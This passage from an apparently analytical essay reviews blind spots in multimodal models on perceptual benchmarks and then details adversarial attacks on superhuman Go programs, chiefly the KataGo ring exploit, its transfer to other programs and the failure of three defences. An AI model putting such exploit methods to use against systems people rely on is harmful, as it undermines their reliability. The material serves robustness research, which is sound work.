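For most groups of perceptual questions, the fitted floor was practically zero. But averages over many questions can hide the ones that never improve, so Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through every model series. In 30.7% of these histories, average accuracy stayed below 20%. In these low-accuracy histories, the probability that the models gave to the right answer was only 1.4 percentage points higher for the most expensive quarter of configurations than for the cheapest quarter, compared with 23.9 points for questions of medium difficulty.

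The floor depended much more on the skill a question required than on the kind of scene. Reading text and identifying objects mostly had floors near zero, while reasoning about aerial photographs had a floor of 78%. Some of the stuck questions may have faulty answer keys. Three people checked 127 questions on which a smaller model had beaten a larger one in Saxena and colleagues' study, and judged 16% to be ambiguous or wrongly marked.

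Neither of these larger studies includes a leading commercial model, because developers do not publish the sizes of those models. The models in the error-floor study have at most 72 billion parameters in their language component. Leading commercial models usually do much better than open ones on the same questions. On HumanSightBench, the three open models scored between 24.0% and 42.2%, while Astra scored 65.6%. Something in how companies build their best models evidently improves performance, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

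### Where the information gets lost

A multimodal model could fail because its image encoder misses the relevant detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines, which would explain why models following one line switch to another where the two cross. If the encoder loses fine detail, enlarging part of the picture should help, because the same object then covers more patches.

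Guo and colleagues let models crop pictures, zoom in and run programs. Across four combinations of model and tools, failures fell from 944 to 759. Overlooked cues fell from 154 to 110, and misidentified objects and people from 181 to 147. Errors about depth, in which a model treats things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space, hardly changed (102 before, 101 after). Cropping a flat picture adds no information about distance, so a person who judges the depth correctly must be using knowledge of how scenes are arranged.

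Visual detail could also be lost when a model converts visual features into words. Chen and colleagues think models describe shapes in words and then reason from the descriptions. In one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro had to find the piece that filled a gap. In its written reasoning, it described one piece as having a "shoulder" and another as having a narrow neck, and it picked the wrong piece. A person would compare the outlines directly.

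Letting a system answer by drawing instead of in words does not seem to be enough to fix these failures. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their questions so that image generators could mark the answer on the picture. The best of the three generators tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. None of the three solved any of the mazes or correctly connected any of the sets of lines. Words could still be the obstacle for systems that answer in words, because image generators are different systems and were scored differently.

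More reasoning in words doesn't make up for the loss either. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at every available level of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold and the score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest level, GPT-5.5 did no better with the pictures than without them. Claude Fable 5 did not improve measurably even when each answer cost 31 times as much. As with the weevil's snout in McDonald and colleagues' experiments, reasoning seems to add little when the visual evidence doesn't reach it.

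In other cases the detail may well reach the language model, but learned expectations override it. Wang and colleagues found that models shown a picture of a five-legged cat often say it has four legs. In one HumanSightBench picture, a comic-style speech bubble contains the made-up word "cirto". Su and colleagues show answers from four models, all of which read the word as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three attempts. The bubble had the spiky outline that artists use for shouting, so "grito" was a sensible guess, but the question asked for the text in the bubble.

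Such expectations improve average performance because they hold in ordinary pictures, where cats have four legs and most words are spelled correctly. They cause errors on the rare images that contradict them, much as relying on fur to recognise cats causes errors on an image of a cat with elephant skin. A more capable system would presumably have better-informed expectations, so whether it avoided these errors would depend on how readily it abandoned its expectations when an image contradicted them.

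There is some direct evidence that information is lost after the encoder. In the earlier experiments on cue-conflict images, the language model's answer followed one cue although the encoder's output contained both. Researchers could examine the five-legged cat in the same way, by training a simple classifier to count legs from the encoder's output. If the classifier found five legs when the model answered four, the error would have arisen after the encoder. The source of the error matters for forecasts because developers can replace an encoder fairly easily, whereas learning when to rely on the image over prior expectations is a more general skill.

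### How quickly the scores have risen

Newer models have improved rapidly on the same questions. The table compares two OpenAI models on HumanSightBench. Both received the pictures at full resolution and had three attempts.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| Judging mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
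| Reading text content | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

Only 25 questions involve following a line, but the improvement from 7 correct to 21 is too large to be just luck. In January, losing track of lines where they cross was one of the clearest weaknesses on BabyVision. The July ActiveVision results also predate Astra, so they are a poor guide to how the newest models would score on its path-following tasks, although those tasks involve longer and more complicated routes.

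Anthropic's models improved too. On Guo and colleagues' questions about everyday inference, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in the ActiveVision test in July, scored 23.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Three earlier collections of questions were designed so that nobody could answer from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues describe them as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

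Tools raise the scores further. Zhang and colleagues let three models work as coding agents, which can write and run programs to analyse a picture. Claude Fable 5's score on ActiveVision rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, and GPT-5.5's from 10.6% to 37.6%. The agents did best on matching and comparing shapes, which a program can do by measuring them. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question, about 25 times as long as a person. A superintelligent system could presumably run such programs much faster, so the delay would matter less.

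The remaining errors show a limit to what tools can add, because a model has to see well enough to detect when its own program is wrong. In a picture of a hedge maze, one agent's program treated a shadowed piece of hedge as a corridor and traced a path straight through it. The agent then inspected an image of the path and wrongly confirmed that it never crossed a hedge. On the path-following tasks, the GPT-5.5 agent solved 1 of 25 questions and the Fable 5 agent solved 10. All three agents failed every question about tangled loops.

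Guo and colleagues' questions contain less that programs can measure. On these questions, tools raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with tools. Both tool-assisted scores come from a subset of 388 questions.

Low scores on new tests also partly reflect how researchers choose the questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks they expected a system to fail if it relied on a single description of the picture. Models will at first score low on such a benchmark even if they have become excellent at almost everything else. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, it can't measure how often models fail on the pictures people actually show them.

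However, selection can't create blind spots. Researchers could find 2,876 questions that people answer easily and models don't answer reliably only because such questions exist. To learn whether blind spots are disappearing, researchers could record how many candidate questions they try before finding one that the best current model fails. If that number rose sharply with each generation of models, blind spots would be getting rarer, even if models still scored low on every new benchmark when it was released.

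## Blind spots in Go programs that already outplay people

The best programs for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, already outplay people. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and KataGo, a free program first published in 2019, is stronger still. Being worse than people therefore doesn't explain these programs' blind spots, though it could explain those of multimodal models, which still see worse than people in many ways.

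For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human. Amateurs could easily beat the program, which won against KataGo only because KataGo made a particular kind of blunder.

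### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network receives the board as a grid, much as an image recogniser receives pixels, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was convolutional. It estimates how likely each move is to be the best one and who is winning. KataGo then simulates many possible continuations. At each of its own turns in a simulation, it tries the move with the highest value of

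V + α × P × √N / (1 + n).

V is how good the positions examined after that move look on average, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N is the number of positions examined so far from this point, n is the number of those that follow the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves that the search has explored little.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, which trained its network to predict which moves its search would choose and which side would win. Without search, the network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is far better than the best human.

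### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues had the attacking program play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters and could make only legal moves.

The first successful attack led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, ending the game in a loss under the scoring rules most common in its training. Some Go players objected that KataGo would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing, and KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker. They then trained a new one.

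The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a large ring, and then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group in the middle. Instead it played elsewhere, and typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed one move before the attacker captured the ring.

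Such rings rarely occur in human games, but an amateur can easily see the danger. KataGo's weakness is a blind spot in much the same sense as an image recogniser's, because the program systematically fails on a class of positions that people easily understand.

People can also exploit this blind spot. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

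### Other programs and deeper search

Other people have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, strong programs built by different teams. The attacking program itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without practice against either. Those rates are low, probably in part because it was still predicting KataGo's replies, but the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of such games, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

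The Go programs share a weakness, much as separately trained image networks share errors. All these programs probably learned in similar ways, so the shared weakness doesn't show that a very different system would make the same mistake.

KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it grew stronger. An attack that beat its strongest version worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. Early attacks on that earlier version worked poorly on the later ones. Further training seems to have removed some weaknesses while leaving or creating others. However, an attack can also fail because its details suit only one version.

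More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won every game when KataGo didn't search, 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so few people could rely on it.

The formula for choosing moves suggests why so much search doesn't solve the problem. Both V and P come from the network that misjudges the ring. If P is low for the move that would save the ring, the search seldom examines it. If the network rates nearly every position as won while the ring is still on the board, V does little to steer the search toward a rescue. The search may then have to reach the capture itself before the danger affects its choice. Longer reasoning in multimodal models is similarly limited when the image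 encoder has missed a detail.

Search does correct some errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lan and colleagues added two stones to a board, making little difference to who was winning. The stones made KataGo play badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions, but at 800 positions its estimate of who was winning barely changed. This attack resembles the altered panda more than the ring attack does, because it makes a small change that should not matter. It is also less realistic than the ring attack, since an opponent can't add stones to the board at will.

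### Three attempts to fix it

The versions of KataGo in these experiments had no special protection against such attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new opponents against each one. All the defended programs failed one of the study's standards because they made blunders that a person of ordinary skill could have reliably avoided by taking over at the right moment.

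KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained such rings or were leading to one. This stopped the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions a move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it then won 47% of its games against the same version searching 4,096 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues later beat two newer versions, using a larger, oblong ring against the second.

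They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One opponent could get KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevented it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and giving away the stones would have been pointless even without it.

The second defence was a longer form of adversarial training. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, each version of KataGo usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the final attacker beat the final version with another variation on the ring. A person would hardly notice the difference between the variations and could defend against all of them in the same way.

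The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch, which can combine information from the whole board at once. The transformer still lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. KataGo's developer had suggested that the ring attack worked because convolutional networks judge groups too locally, in which case the transformer might have resisted it.

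The table gives the main results. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was based on, with the power used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's relative training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
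| Trained on constructed positions, December 2023 (two-stone attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on constructed positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on constructed positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training, final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
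| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute rather than 14% because they used a higher estimate of that compute. The attack on the transformer took 467% of the compute used to train the transformer, but most of that went into training the original attacker. Retraining the attacker took less compute than training the transformer.

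The defences did make attacks harder. The May 2024 attacker needed about 65% more computing power than the original one, and won less often at the same search depth. After nine rounds of adversarial training, the separate attacker that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions won only 4% when it searched 4,096. A user who could run the extra search would be fairly safe from that attacker, but not from the final one.

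Adversarial training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original won 66% of its games against the version with nine rounds of adversarial training when both searched 4,096 positions. Perfect play would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit, so the rules of Go don't force a trade-off like the one in the theorem about image labels. The loss of strength presumably reflects limits of the training or the network.

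The transformer is the weakest of the three tests of superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues estimated that it played at the level of top humans when searching 32,768 positions per move, while their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at that depth. In the games it lost to the retrained attacker, it searched twice as many positions, so its level was probably near or slightly above that of the best humans, whereas KataGo's is far above.

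### What might cause the weakness

Convolution is unlikely to be the sole cause, since the transformer also lost. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may seldom face an opponent who builds rings on purpose. In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the possible games.

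A reader of *Beyond the Board*, the team's 2024 summary of the experiments, had blamed convolution but accepted that the transformer result counted against this. The reader suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster for so many moves that the network doesn't detect it. That would fit the two-stone attack and the separate attacker in the table, which both worked much less well against deeper search. It is harder to reconcile with the original ring attack, which still worked against a search of ten million positions.

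Networks that mix convolution and attention may resist the attack better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on a million human games. One was fully convolutional, while three of the other's ten blocks were transformer blocks. The original attacker then played each network 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%.

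Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, though. The original attacker had won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 positions a move, but the retrained attacker usually won even at 65,536. The mixed network's lower losses show that it evaluates these rings better, but not that it would resist an attacker trained against it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, a summer 2026 announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. No published test seems to show whether the ring attack still works on them.

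### How far the comparison with a superintelligent system holds

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go. The programs train against an opponent from the start, their attackers can make only legal moves, and search lets them check the network's initial evaluation. If far superhuman average performance were enough to remove exploitable errors, it should have removed them in Go. A superintelligent system handling photographs, language and the physical world would face many more kinds of attack.

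But the comparison is also unfair to a superintelligent system in some ways. KataGo's network stays fixed during play, so it plays no better after losing a hundred games to the same ring. A person who lost twice that way would probably ask what had gone wrong, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, which KataGo has no way to take in. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

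The ring attack is only partly about perception. KataGo's input contains all the stones, but the program misevaluates how their arrangement will affect the rest of the game. This is closer to the failures on visual anagrams, where a network recognises small parts but misses the whole, than to the altered panda, where a faint pattern misled GoogLeNet. The Go results therefore provide little evidence about whether a superintelligent recogniser would resist invisible changes to a photograph.

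The Go results refute one premise of the optimistic argument, that a system performing at or above human level represents what it sees at least as well as a person does. KataGo outplays every human, yet it represents the danger to a ring of stones worse than an amateur does. This one counterexample shows that the premise doesn't hold as a general rule, but not how often it fails.

A defender could reply that KataGo isn't superhuman. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprinted news story from 2024, KataGo's original developer, David Wu, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The defender could keep the premise by requiring superhuman play in the worst cases, but then nobody could tell from a system's victories whether it qualified. The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't require this either.

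The premise that blind spots come from limited competence holds in a weaker form. KataGo lacks a specific skill, and a program that judged every ring correctly would not lose this way. But nobody could have told from KataGo's general strength that the skill was missing. People used the program for three years before anyone is known to have exploited the weakness.

The Go results don't test the remaining premise, that representations as good as a person's are no easier to exploit, because KataGo's representation of rings is worse than a person's. They also don't show whether a system could repair itself. Adding a small share of extra practice games stopped a known attack, so a system that noticed its losses could correct each weakness with little extra training. To keep a determined attacker from beating it, the system would also have to find each new variation before the attacker did, and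 in the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.
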